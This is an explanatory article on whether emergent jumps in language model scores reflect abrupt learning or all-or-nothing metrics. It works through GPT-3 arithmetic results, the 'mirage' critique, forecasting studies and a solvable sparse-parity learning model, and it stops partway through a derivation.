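# Sudden Jumps in Language Model Abilities: Learning Dynamics or Choice of Metric?

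## Where a jump in a score can come from

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. Developers improve these models mainly by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training text and computing power. As they do, scores on most tests rise gradually, but some stay near the level of guessing for a long time and then rise steeply. Since 2022, many researchers have called the skills behind these steep rises emergent abilities.

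Researchers disagree about what causes sudden jumps in scores. A skill may stay almost absent for a long stretch of training and then develop quickly. Or the jump may come from the test, because scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers hides slow progress until it is almost complete. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces the subject as contested.

### Next-token prediction and loss

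Pretraining is the long first phase of training, which uses general text. The model reads a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Each round of adjustments is called a training step.

The per-token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, 0.1 gives 2.30 and 0.01 gives 4.61. Pretraining loss, often called cross-entropy loss, is the average penalty over the training text, and perplexity is the exponential of this loss.

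This average falls in a very regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, at sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Given enough data and training, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076, with N₀ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 3.37 nats for a model with 10 million parameters, 2.83 for 100 million and 2.38 for a billion. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct token rises from 3.4% to 5.9% to 9.3%. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws for the amount of data, with exponent 0.095, and for computing power, with exponent 0.050. After an unsteady start, the loss within a single training run also fell predictably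 with the number of steps.

Later fits usually add a constant to the power law. According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), this constant is usually interpreted as the loss that no model can remove, because natural text is never fully predictable. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it remains unclear why the rest of the loss should follow a power law. The loss curve has no visible break, but the loss is an average over every kind of token, so a smooth curve doesn't show whether any one skill improves gradually or jumps.

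### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above random. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), a critique centered on GPT-3's arithmetic, splits emergence into sharpness, meaning that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have foreseen the scale at which this happens. A sharp rise can still occur at a predictable scale.

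Two-digit addition is a good example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports a test of eight models on 2,000 random problems such as 48 plus 76. Each prompt began with 50 solved examples, and only exact answers counted as correct.

| Parameters | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2.0% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 8.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% | 100.0% |

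The model with 13 billion parameters scored 55.5%, whereas extrapolating the trend from the first six models would have given about 15%.

The model size at which a score jumps depends on the model family as well as the task. On a harder mix of arithmetic problems, Wei and colleagues found the jump at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a family of Google models. They also counted 14 tasks on which PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters while the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, both more than twice that size, did not. Better training data may be one reason.

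Forecasts can also fail in the other direction. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

### Scoring rules

Exact match scores an answer 1 if every token is correct and 0 otherwise. For 48 plus 76, the answer 124 scores 1, while 123 and 95 both score 0, even though 123 is closer.

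Token edit distance gives those two wrong answers different scores. It is the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one, so a lower score is better. If each digit is a token, 123 is one edit away from 124, and 95 is three edits away (two replacements and an insertion).

The other two rules apply to questions with fixed options. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option gets more probability than every other option, and 0 otherwise. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.34 and the three wrong options 0.36, 0.20 and 0.10, the grade is 0. If further training swaps the top two probabilities, the grade becomes 1, although each has changed by only 0.02.

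The Brier score reflects the size of that movement. It is the sum, over all options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The best possible score is 0, and the swap lowers the model's score from 0.62 to 0.58. The Brier score and the log-probability of the correct answer are both continuous metrics, which means they change gradually with the model's probabilities.

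Exact match is still a reasonable scoring rule. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, Wei points out that a person who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and not very useful.

### Axes, and the width of a jump

Researchers plot jumps along four different horizontal axes:

- **Training time** follows a single run through its checkpoints, the copies of the model that its developers save along the way.
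- **Data** is the amount of text, either across separate runs or within one. During a single pass through the text it grows in step with training time.
- **Model size** compares networks that developers trained separately, so each point on the curve is a different model.
- **Pretraining loss** places each model or checkpoint by how well it predicts text, whatever mix of size and data got it there.

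Many graphs show the computing power used in training instead, which is roughly six operations per parameter per token of training text. The choice hardly matters for GPT-3, since all eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens and computing power rose with size. It does matter for other models, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and Gopher has 280 billion, so they are far apart on a graph of model size, even though training them took nearly the same computing power.

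A jump is a rise in a task score that takes up a small part of the plotted range. The 10–90 width measures how narrow the rise is, as the horizontal distance over which the curve climbs from 10% to 90% of its final height. Where guessing earns points, as on a four-option exam, the height must be measured from the chance level.

The width depends heavily on the scale of the axis. For example, a score that rises by one point for every billion parameters and reaches 100 at 100 billion is a straight line on a linear axis, with a 10–90 width of 80% of the range. On a logarithmic axis from 100 million to 100 billion, where each tenfold increase takes up equal space, the same score stays below 10 for two thirds of the way and then rises steeply, so its width is 32% of the range.

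A rise early in training looks more gradual on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one. A skill that arrives between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 100,000-step run takes up 1% of a linear axis, but 10% of a logarithmic axis that begins at step 100. Plotting the score against pretraining loss has much the same effect as using a logarithmic axis, because each further drop in loss requires a multiple of the earlier resources.

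Some critics have argued that the jumps appear only because model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Wei redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic curve on a linear axis and still found the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters, though the plot was harder to read. Wei also argues that a logarithmic axis is the natural choice because developers increase model size by multiples. PaLM, for instance, comes in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

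A score can also seem to jump because few model sizes were tested. In the addition results above, the score passes 10% somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and 90% somewhere between 13 and 175 billion. The climb between those two scores may therefore have taken anywhere from a twofold to a 65-fold increase in size, or 9% to 58% of the logarithmic axis. Wei grants that testing more sizes in between might show a continuous curve, but holds that the rise still could not be predicted from the flat part.

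### From resources to score

Between the resources that developers put in and the score they read off, there are two intermediate quantities:

resources → skill strength → per-token probability → score

Skill strength is how much of a target skill the model's output contains, from 0 (none) to its full value. A model with a little skill at addition gives the correct digits somewhat more probability than guessing would. The scoring rule then turns those probabilities into points.

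Metric-induced emergence is a jump created by the scoring rule while per-token probabilities improve gradually. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability, its expected exact-match score is that probability raised to the fifth power. Improving from 0.5 to 0.7 per token raises the score from 3% to 17%, while an equal improvement from 0.7 to 0.9 raises it from 17% to 59%. The multiple-choice grade changes even more abruptly on each question, but the average over an exam jumps only if many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same point.

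Dynamics-driven abruptness arises in the first step of the chain, from resources to skill strength. It is a jump in what the model has learned, caused by the way gradient training changes parameters. In exactly solvable models of sparse parity tasks, for example, a skill grows slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. The per-token probabilities for that skill jump with it, and so does any reasonable score.

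*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) links jumps to a threshold in pretraining loss. A task score stays at chance while the loss is above the threshold and rises once the loss falls below it. The threshold identifies when a jump occurs, but not which step of the chain produces it.

Both kinds of jump can occur in one curve, and it was unclear from early data how much each contributed. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that when researchers asked GPT-3 models for the first and second presidents of the United States, loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as model size grew. Yet the answers changed in stages. Tiny models gave the right names no significant probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only still larger ones distinguished between the two questions.

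Wei and colleagues found a similar mixture in LaMDA on six tasks where scores jumped. The loss on the correct answers was already falling at model sizes where the ordinary scores were flat, which is consistent with the scoring method causing the jump. But on the three tasks that required the model to write out an answer, the loss curve also bent at the scale where the score jumped.

### What each explanation predicts

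Four kinds of experiment can pull the explanations apart.

| Change | If scoring makes the jump | If learning makes the jump |
|---|---|---|
| A continuous metric for the same models | The jump turns into a gradual rise | The jump remains |
| A much larger test set | Small models score slightly above chance and improve steadily | Small models stay at or very near chance |
| A new seed | Scores vary around one typical value | Some runs have the skill and others lack it, or they gain it at different times |
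| An alteration inside the model | No single part accounts for the jump | Disabling a particular part removes the skill, and blocking its formation delays or prevents the jump |

Changing the metric is the easiest of these experiments, but averaging can hide abrupt learning. If a model learns a hundred small skills abruptly, each at a different moment, the mean log-probability over all of them will rise smoothly. A smooth curve is therefore stronger evidence of gradual learning when it comes from one narrow type of question. It is also more direct evidence about whether an ability appears suddenly than about whether its appearance can be predicted. Wei replied to the critics that nobody had yet shown how to forecast exact-match scores from the smoother measures.

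The size of the test set matters because a test cannot detect a success rate much below one divided by the number of questions. On the 2,000 addition problems, the lowest possible score above zero is 0.05%. A model whose true success rate is 0.01% would get every problem wrong about four times out of five, so its progress up to that point would usually not show in the score. With 200,000 problems, it would get about 20 right. Such small gains can also occur when learning is abrupt, because an S-shaped curve rises slightly before its steep section. The scoring explanation also predicts the size of the gains, which should match what the per-token probabilities imply.

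The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Steep scoring rules magnify small differences between runs. If a five-token answer counts only when every token is right, 80% accuracy per token gives a score of 33%, and 85% gives 44%. This spreads the scores out but doesn't separate them into two groups. Abrupt learning can separate them if chance determines whether a run has passed the steep part of its learning curve by the time of the test. Averaging over seeds then produces a gentle slope that no single run followed, so each run's results have to be shown separately.

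Experiments on a model's internals take the most work. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compact internal mechanism explains it. They ask whether such a mechanism tracks the ability and whether interfering with it changes the behaviour. Explaining a jump also depends on when the mechanism forms, because one that grows slowly throughout training can be just as necessary to a skill as one that forms within a few hundred steps, but only the fast one would show that the jump happened in learning.

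## GPT-3 arithmetic scored by exact match

GPT-3's arithmetic scores were among the most prominent examples of a jump when Schaeffer and colleagues published their critique in 2023. They argued that the models made steady gains per token, that exact-match scoring made these gains look like a jump, and that small test sets made the jump look sharper. They claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appear to come from the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

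GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the experiments used the versions that OpenAI offered in March 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that is now also old, scored 96.4% on a set of grade-school word problems, according to Berti and colleagues. The argument is also now part of ordinary practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the choice of metric the first thing to check in any claim of emergence, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain some reported cases but not all. GPT-3's arithmetic is still worth working through because the published scores are detailed enough to test the explanation.

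### From loss to accuracy

The argument begins with a power law of the kind that Kaplan and colleagues fitted. Suppose that the loss on each token of the answer falls with the number of parameters N as

loss per token = (N/c)^α

where c is a constant and α is negative. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so the model gives each correct token a probability of exp(−(N/c)^α). Exact match requires all L tokens of the answer to be right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

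accuracy = exp(−(N/c)^α)^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

Token edit distance adds up errors instead of multiplying probabilities. If we ignore extra and missing tokens, the expected distance is the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − exp(−(N/c)^α)).

For illustration, take α = −0.5, a loss of 1 nat at a billion parameters (so c = 10⁹) and answers of five tokens:

| Parameters | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
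| Loss per token (nats) | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Probability of each correct token | 37% | 73% | 90% | 97% |
| Exact match | 0.7% | 21% | 61% | 85% |
| Expected number of wrong tokens | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Between one and ten billion parameters, the probability of each correct token doubles and exact match grows thirtyfold.

A short test could miss the start of this climb. The unrounded accuracy at a billion parameters is 0.67%, so the model would get all of 100 questions wrong with probability (1 − 0.0067)^100, or 51%. On 2,000 questions it would get about 13 right. Larger tests help only up to a point, because at 100 million parameters the formula gives about one correct answer in seven million.

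### Rescoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four sizes of GPT-3 available through OpenAI's interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in every prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped suddenly as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. Performance on this metric also worsened roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the formula implies.

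They then generated more problems, and on the larger test sets every model scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had already reported nonzero accuracy for the smallest GPT-3 model, which answered 0.15% of three-digit additions correctly, or three out of 2,000.

Berti and colleagues object that the graph of the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. A linear axis would hide the tiny success rates that the graph was meant to show. But Berti and colleagues are right that accuracy still jumps, and the larger test showed only that the curve starts slightly above zero. The important question is whether the jump has the size and position that the formula predicts, and the paper claims only a qualitative match. Berti and colleagues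 note that the paper gives no error bounds or statistical tests.

The choice of model sizes is a more serious weakness. The experiment includes no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, yet GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition rises most steeply between 6.7 and 13 billion. If the edit-distance curve also bends sharply at 13 billion, testing these four models could not reveal it.

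### BIG-Bench and LaMDA

Other companies' models were not open to the public, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results for them from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They reasoned that if a model has really changed abruptly, the jump should appear under every reasonable metric.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" searched for jumps using an emergence score from the BIG-Bench project. The score is the difference between a model family's best and worst results, divided by the typical change between adjacent model sizes (the square root of the median squared change). It is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst. Four models that improve in equal steps score 3, and a family that stays flat and then leaps scores far higher. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-labelled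 list of emergent abilities, jumps occurred under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and over 92% of the jumps occurred under two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

Berti and colleagues consider the cutoff for the emergence score too strict. They report that the cutoff was 100, but scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successive models look like a jump and give an emergence score of only 8.5. This is a fair criticism of the automatic search, but the hand-labelled list uses no cutoff and points to the same few metrics.

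The 92% figure is harder to interpret if most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two scoring rules, because most jumps would then occur under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the other metrics rarely show jumps. They also warn that noise alone will make a few results look like jumps, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper's estimate is about a million).

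Wei and colleagues had reported a counterexample in 2022. On three tasks with written answers, LaMDA's performance jumped under every metric that BIG-Bench provided, including some that give partial credit. But scores on a metric that gives partial credit can still change sharply. Two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare sequences of words with a reference answer, and both dropped sharply in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because the score depends on matching four-word sequences and the answer is too short to contain one.

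This reply does not cover the bends that Wei and colleagues found in the loss itself, which a scoring rule applied afterwards cannot have caused. Wei later pointed to a large one on a task involving transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet.

The LaMDA models also allowed a direct test, since BIG-Bench had published their outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The sample was small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks, and one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under the original metric either. Multiple-choice scoring also depends on the wrong options, which the exact-match formula leaves out.

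### Jumps on demand in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no abrupt jumps in image models, so they tried to create some by changing the metric. They trained small autoencoders, which compress and then rebuild images, on a standard set of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the autoencoders grew. They then counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the count jumped.

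The other two experiments used scoring modeled on exact match. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when they had to classify every image in a short sequence correctly. A small convolutional network showed the same pattern on sets of handwritten digits.

These experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce a jump on its own, but they cannot show that this happened with GPT-3. Showing that would require the formula to produce a rise as steep as the one in GPT-3's scores.

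### How steep the formula's curve can be

A longer answer lowers the score at every model size, but on a logarithmic axis it doesn't make the climb steeper. The paper does not state this; it is a derivation from the paper's formula. The factor L can move inside the power:

L(N/c)^α = (N / (c × L^(1/|α|)))^α

Going from a one-token answer to an L-token answer therefore moves the curve to the right without changing its shape, multiplying every model size by L^(1/|α|). With α = −0.5 and five tokens, the multiplier is 25. A model with one billion parameters gets 37% of one-token answers right, and a model needs 25 billion parameters to get the same share of five-token answers right.

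The 10–90 width follows in the same way. Accuracy reaches 10% when L(N/c)^α has fallen to 2.303 and 90% when it has fallen to 0.105, which is 21.9 times smaller. N must therefore grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/|α|), or 1.34/|α| decades (powers of ten), regardless of L. With α = −0.5, the width is 2.7 decades, a 480-fold increase in size. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for overall loss, it would be almost 18 decades. For accuracy to rise from 10% to 90% within a single doubling of model size, α would have to be about −4.4.

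Accuracy on longer answers appears to rise more abruptly in the paper's graphs because every graph starts at the same model size. In the worked example, if the graph starts at one billion parameters, the one-token curve begins at 37%, so much of its rise is already over. The five-token curve begins near zero, so the graph shows a flat stretch before the rise.

GPT-3's published scores make it possible to check how steep the real gains were. If the formula holds, −ln(accuracy) is a power of N, and any two models give an estimate of |α| in which L cancels out. The scores in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, from prompts with 50 solved examples, imply these values:

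| Implied steepness, \|α\| | 125M to 6.7B | 6.7B to 13B | 13B to 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 0.15 | 1.94 | above 2 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The gains on addition become more than ten times steeper after 6.7 billion parameters, and the gains on multiplication become about three times steeper after 13 billion. Neither follows a single power law, which would give the same value across each row.

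Lucky guesses may distort the low values on the left. For three-digit addition, a power law with an exponent of about 0.94 fits the three largest models well. Extended to smaller models, it predicts one correct answer in 65,000 for the model with 2.7 billion parameters, but that model got 15 out of 2,000. If those 15 came from guesses or shortcuts, one power law might describe the real skill after all. But its exponent would be twelve times that of the overall loss, and compounding over several tokens cannot explain that steepness, because the number of tokens, L, cancels out.

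The compounding explanation fits GPT-3's addition results even less well if the steps differ in difficulty. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that when each step of a task follows its own power law, the implied exponent for the whole task falls as models grow. Improvement on the easy steps drives the early gains, and the hardest step then limits further gains. GPT-3's exponents on addition rise instead.

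Exact match can also sharpen a curve in a way the formula doesn't cover. The formula assumes that the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If the model instead always outputs its most probable token, a digit switches from wrong to right when the correct token becomes the most probable one, much as an option does under the multiple-choice grade. If many questions switch at similar model sizes, the average score rises steeply. The scoring could therefore still be responsible for part of GPT-3's jump.

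### Whether token errors are independent

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but the formula can hold without it. The probability of sampling a given sequence of tokens is always the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. So if each token's loss is measured with the correct earlier tokens in place, exp(−L × average loss) is the exact probability of that sequence, however strongly the tokens depend on one another.

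The most serious problem is the assumption that all tokens are equally hard. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, tested this on multiplication with Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. For products of two five-digit numbers, the version with 13 billion parameters gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. Arithmetically, the last digit is easier, because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors, whereas the first digit can depend on the whole calculation. When the researchers supplied all the earlier digits of the answer, the probability of the correct last digit rose to 0.43, although those digits are of no use in calculating it. The averages cover ten problems for each combination of lengths. Mistral-7B, another open model, showed the same pattern.

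Digit errors therefore tend to occur together, which weakens the effect of compounding. Suppose each of five digits is right 70% of the time. Exact-match accuracy is then 17% if the errors are independent, but 70%, the same as per-digit accuracy, if the digits are always right or wrong together.

The number of tokens in each answer is also uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues count one per digit, but *Language Model Behavior* (2023) points out that fixed vocabularies split large numbers in unpredictable ways. For example, Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4's vocabulary can encode 123 as one, two or three tokens. If GPT-3 wrote the sum of 48 and 76 as a single token, errors could not compound across tokens in its exact-match score on that problem.

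### What edit distance rewards

Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so an answer of 2724 is only one edit away but off by 7,000. Conversely, 9999 is only 1 less than 10000 but five edits away from it.

The best reply is that edit distance only has to change in step with the error rate per token, so that a jump under exact match can be traced to smooth improvement in that rate. It can do this even if it is a poor measure of mathematical understanding.

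A model can get a digit right without doing the full calculation. Gambardella and colleagues think Llama 2 probably finds first digits by rounding. For 592 times 392, it may in effect compute 600 times 400, which gives 240,000 and the correct first digit of 232,064. Scoring by edit distance gives credit for that digit. If small models get better at rounding and larger ones learn to do the full calculation, edit-distance scores could improve smoothly even though the skill that exact match tests appears suddenly.

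A better continuous metric would depend on every part of the answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses the largest loss on any answer token, which stays high until the model can produce even the hardest digit.

### Tasks with many steps

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepts the calculation but does not think that all emergent abilities are a mirage. In the blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak compares the models to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to near certainty. Barak argues that many real tasks resemble the hurdle. One mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning, and people may not know how to break a task into simpler steps before a model has solved it. Even a precise forecast of a model's loss might therefore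 not reveal which new tasks the model will solve.

Barak and Schaeffer et al. largely agree about the cause of the jump but differ on whether a jump with this cause is important. The answer depends on the horizontal axis. Plotted against reliability per step, success on a 100-step task rises very abruptly. A model with 99% reliability completes the task 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% reliability completes it 90% of the time. But this improvement requires a tenfold reduction in loss, which at α = −0.5 takes a hundred times as many parameters. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the curve for 100 steps is exactly as wide as the curve for one step, but is shifted to models 10,000 times larger.

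Under a power law, long tasks become possible late, but not suddenly. Barak's worry about forecasting still applies, because no one can predict where a task's curve will lie without knowing how many steps the task has.

### Forecasting exact-match scores

Wei defends exact match because people who ask for a sum want the exact answer. That argument establishes which score to care about, but not what causes the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves grant that the best metric may depend on human preferences.

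Wei also objected that nobody had shown how to forecast exact-match scores from smoother measures. This objection is harder to answer. Several groups have worked on such forecasts since 2023.

Hu and colleagues kept exact scoring but made the test more sensitive by letting a model attempt each question up to 100,000 times until it succeeded, rather than by adding questions. This can reveal success rates as low as about one in 100,000. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On three tasks, the success rate followed the same formula that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. One of these was Emoji Movie, which asks a model to name a film from a string of emoji and is often cited by researchers as an example of emergence. From the smaller models, the team predicted that the largest would succeed on 0.24% of attempts, and it succeeded on 0.26%. For a set of programming problems,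 they used a more detailed method that fitted each problem separately and also used the loss. It predicted 5.99%, which was correct to two decimal places.

The formula failed on five of eight other tasks, in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. Success on these five grew faster and faster relative to the formula, as it does in GPT-3's addition scores. The other three tasks had too few usable measurements. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have several internal ways of reaching an answer, and that one that improves quickly with size eventually overtakes one that improves slowly. A curve based on two such ways fitted the data better, but they call their test of the idea superficial, and each task had only 20 questions.

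Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, applied a formula of the same form to much larger models. They used training compute C in place of the number of parameters:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted A and α separately for each of 12 benchmarks. They then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on grade-school word problems scored by exact match.

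*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses smooth substitutes for accuracy, of the kind Wei had in mind, to forecast accuracy after 1.4 million training steps from checkpoints in the first 80,000. This is an 18-fold extrapolation in compute.

Wei's original challenge was to predict the rise from models that are still on the flat part of the curve. Hu and colleagues started with such models on Emoji Movie, but their largest model was also still on the flat part, with a success rate that an ordinary test would barely distinguish from zero. Krajewski and colleagues predicted high scores, but they excluded every run that scored less than five points above chance because those results were too noisy to fit.

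## Sparse parity tasks with an exactly solvable learning curve

Compounding over tokens cannot explain how steeply GPT-3's addition scores rise, so part of that jump may come from learning itself. Nobody can write down an equation for how GPT-3 learned to add, but in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) solved an equation for the growth of each skill in a much simpler family of tasks and compared the solution with trained neural networks. In the solution, a skill stays near zero for a long time and then grows quickly, even though the measurement has no threshold. The model predicts when each skill will appear, in line with the view in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a useful toy model should predict a curve and not merely offer an analogy.

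### The task

A group of bits has even parity if it contains an even number of ones, and odd parity otherwise. In a sparse parity task, a network receives a long string of random bits and has to output the parity of a few of them. The relevant positions stay the same throughout training, but the input doesn't identify them. Nam and colleagues used 32-bit strings with three relevant positions, so there were 4,960 possible combinations of positions.

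Knowing only some of the positions doesn't help a network predict the answer in this task. If it has found two of the three, the answer still depends on the third bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network can do no better than guess.

Multitask sparse parity, which Eric Michaud and others introduced in 2023, mixes several of these tasks in one training set. Each task has its own three positions and counts as one skill. The input starts with extra bits, exactly one of which is on, to show which skill the network needs. With five skills, the input has 37 bits.

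Some skills come up far more often than others. The probability P_k that an example needs skill k is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a constant the researchers choose. With five skills and α = 0.6, the skills' shares of the examples are about 59%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 5%.

The network outputs a number, which should be +S for even parity and −S for odd. Nam and colleagues set S to 5 in most of their tests. To measure skill strength, R, they multiplied each output by +1 if the true parity was even and by −1 if it was odd, then averaged the results over 20,000 random strings. R is 0 if the output has no linear relation to the parity, and S once the network has fully learned the skill.

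R is a continuous metric. If all the outputs for a skill double, R doubles too, whether or not those outputs are close to the correct value. A jump in R therefore cannot come from all-or-nothing scoring.

### A skill as a product of two parameters

The solvable model is much simpler than a network. It already contains a function that computes the parity for each skill, and training only has to turn up the volume of that function. Two parameters, a and b, control the volume of each skill, and the skill strength is their product:

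R = ab

The product imitates the layers of a neural network, where a signal passes through one weight and then another. The model's total error is the average squared error over all examples, so skill k contributes ½P_k(S − R)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each parameter moves in the direction that reduces this error, at a speed set by the learning rate η:

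da/dt = ηP_k b(S − R)

db/dt = ηP_k a(S − R)

The speed of a depends on the size of b, and the speed of b depends on the size of a. The product rule of calculus gives the growth of the skill strength:

dR/dt = b(da/dt) + a(db/dt) = ηP_k(a² + b²)(S − R)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, because their equations are mirror images. Then a² + b² = 2R, and the equation becomes

dR/dt = 2ηP_k R(S − R)

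The factor S − R is the remaining error. It is largest at the start, but growth is slow then because the other factor, the skill's strength R, is close to zero. Growth speeds up as the skill gets stronger and slows again only when little error remains.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by R(S − R). The result is that the logarithm of R/(S − R) rises at the constant rate 2ηP_k S. Solving for R gives

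R(t)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R(0) − 1) e^(−2ηP_k S t))

where R(0) is the strength at the start of training. This is the logistic curve, a symmetrical S shape, or sigmoid.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived the same kind of curve before the debate about language models, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear operation between them. Such a network can compute only linear functions of its input, but its training is nonlinear because the weights of different layers are multiplied together. Under suitable starting conditions, learning splits into independent patterns that link inputs to outputs. The network learns each pattern along its own sigmoid curve, starting with the strongest. Nam and colleagues replaced these patterns with parity functions.

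### The same skill with one parameter

The importance of the product is easiest to see by removing it. Suppose a single parameter w sets the skill strength, so that R = w. Gradient flow then gives

dR/dt = ηP_k(S − R)

and, starting from zero,

R(t)/S = 1 − e^(−ηP_k t)

Growth now depends only on the remaining error, so the skill grows fastest at the beginning and has no plateau. The next table compares the two models for S = 1, with time in units of 1/(2ηP_k). The two-parameter skill starts at a strength of 0.001.

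| Time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |
| One parameter | 0% | 63% | 86% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Both models have the same parity functions, data and loss, so the plateau and the steep rise come entirely from multiplying a and b.

The plateau also requires both parameters to start small. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a² − b² stays constant during training, so a large initial gap between them never closes. With S = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the skill begins with the slow growth shown in the table if a and b are both about 0.032. If a = 1 and b = 0.001, the strength is the same but grows about 500 times faster at first. The large parameter barely changes in relative terms, so nearly all the learning comes from changes in the small one, and the curve looks much like that of the one-parameter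 model. A network with several layers therefore doesn't always learn in jumps.

### The length of the plateau and the width of the rise

The skill is half learned when the exponential term equals 1, which happens at

midpoint = ln(S/R(0) − 1) / (2ηP_k S)

Between 10% and 90% of full strength, the ratio R/(S − R) grows from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The 10–90 width is therefore

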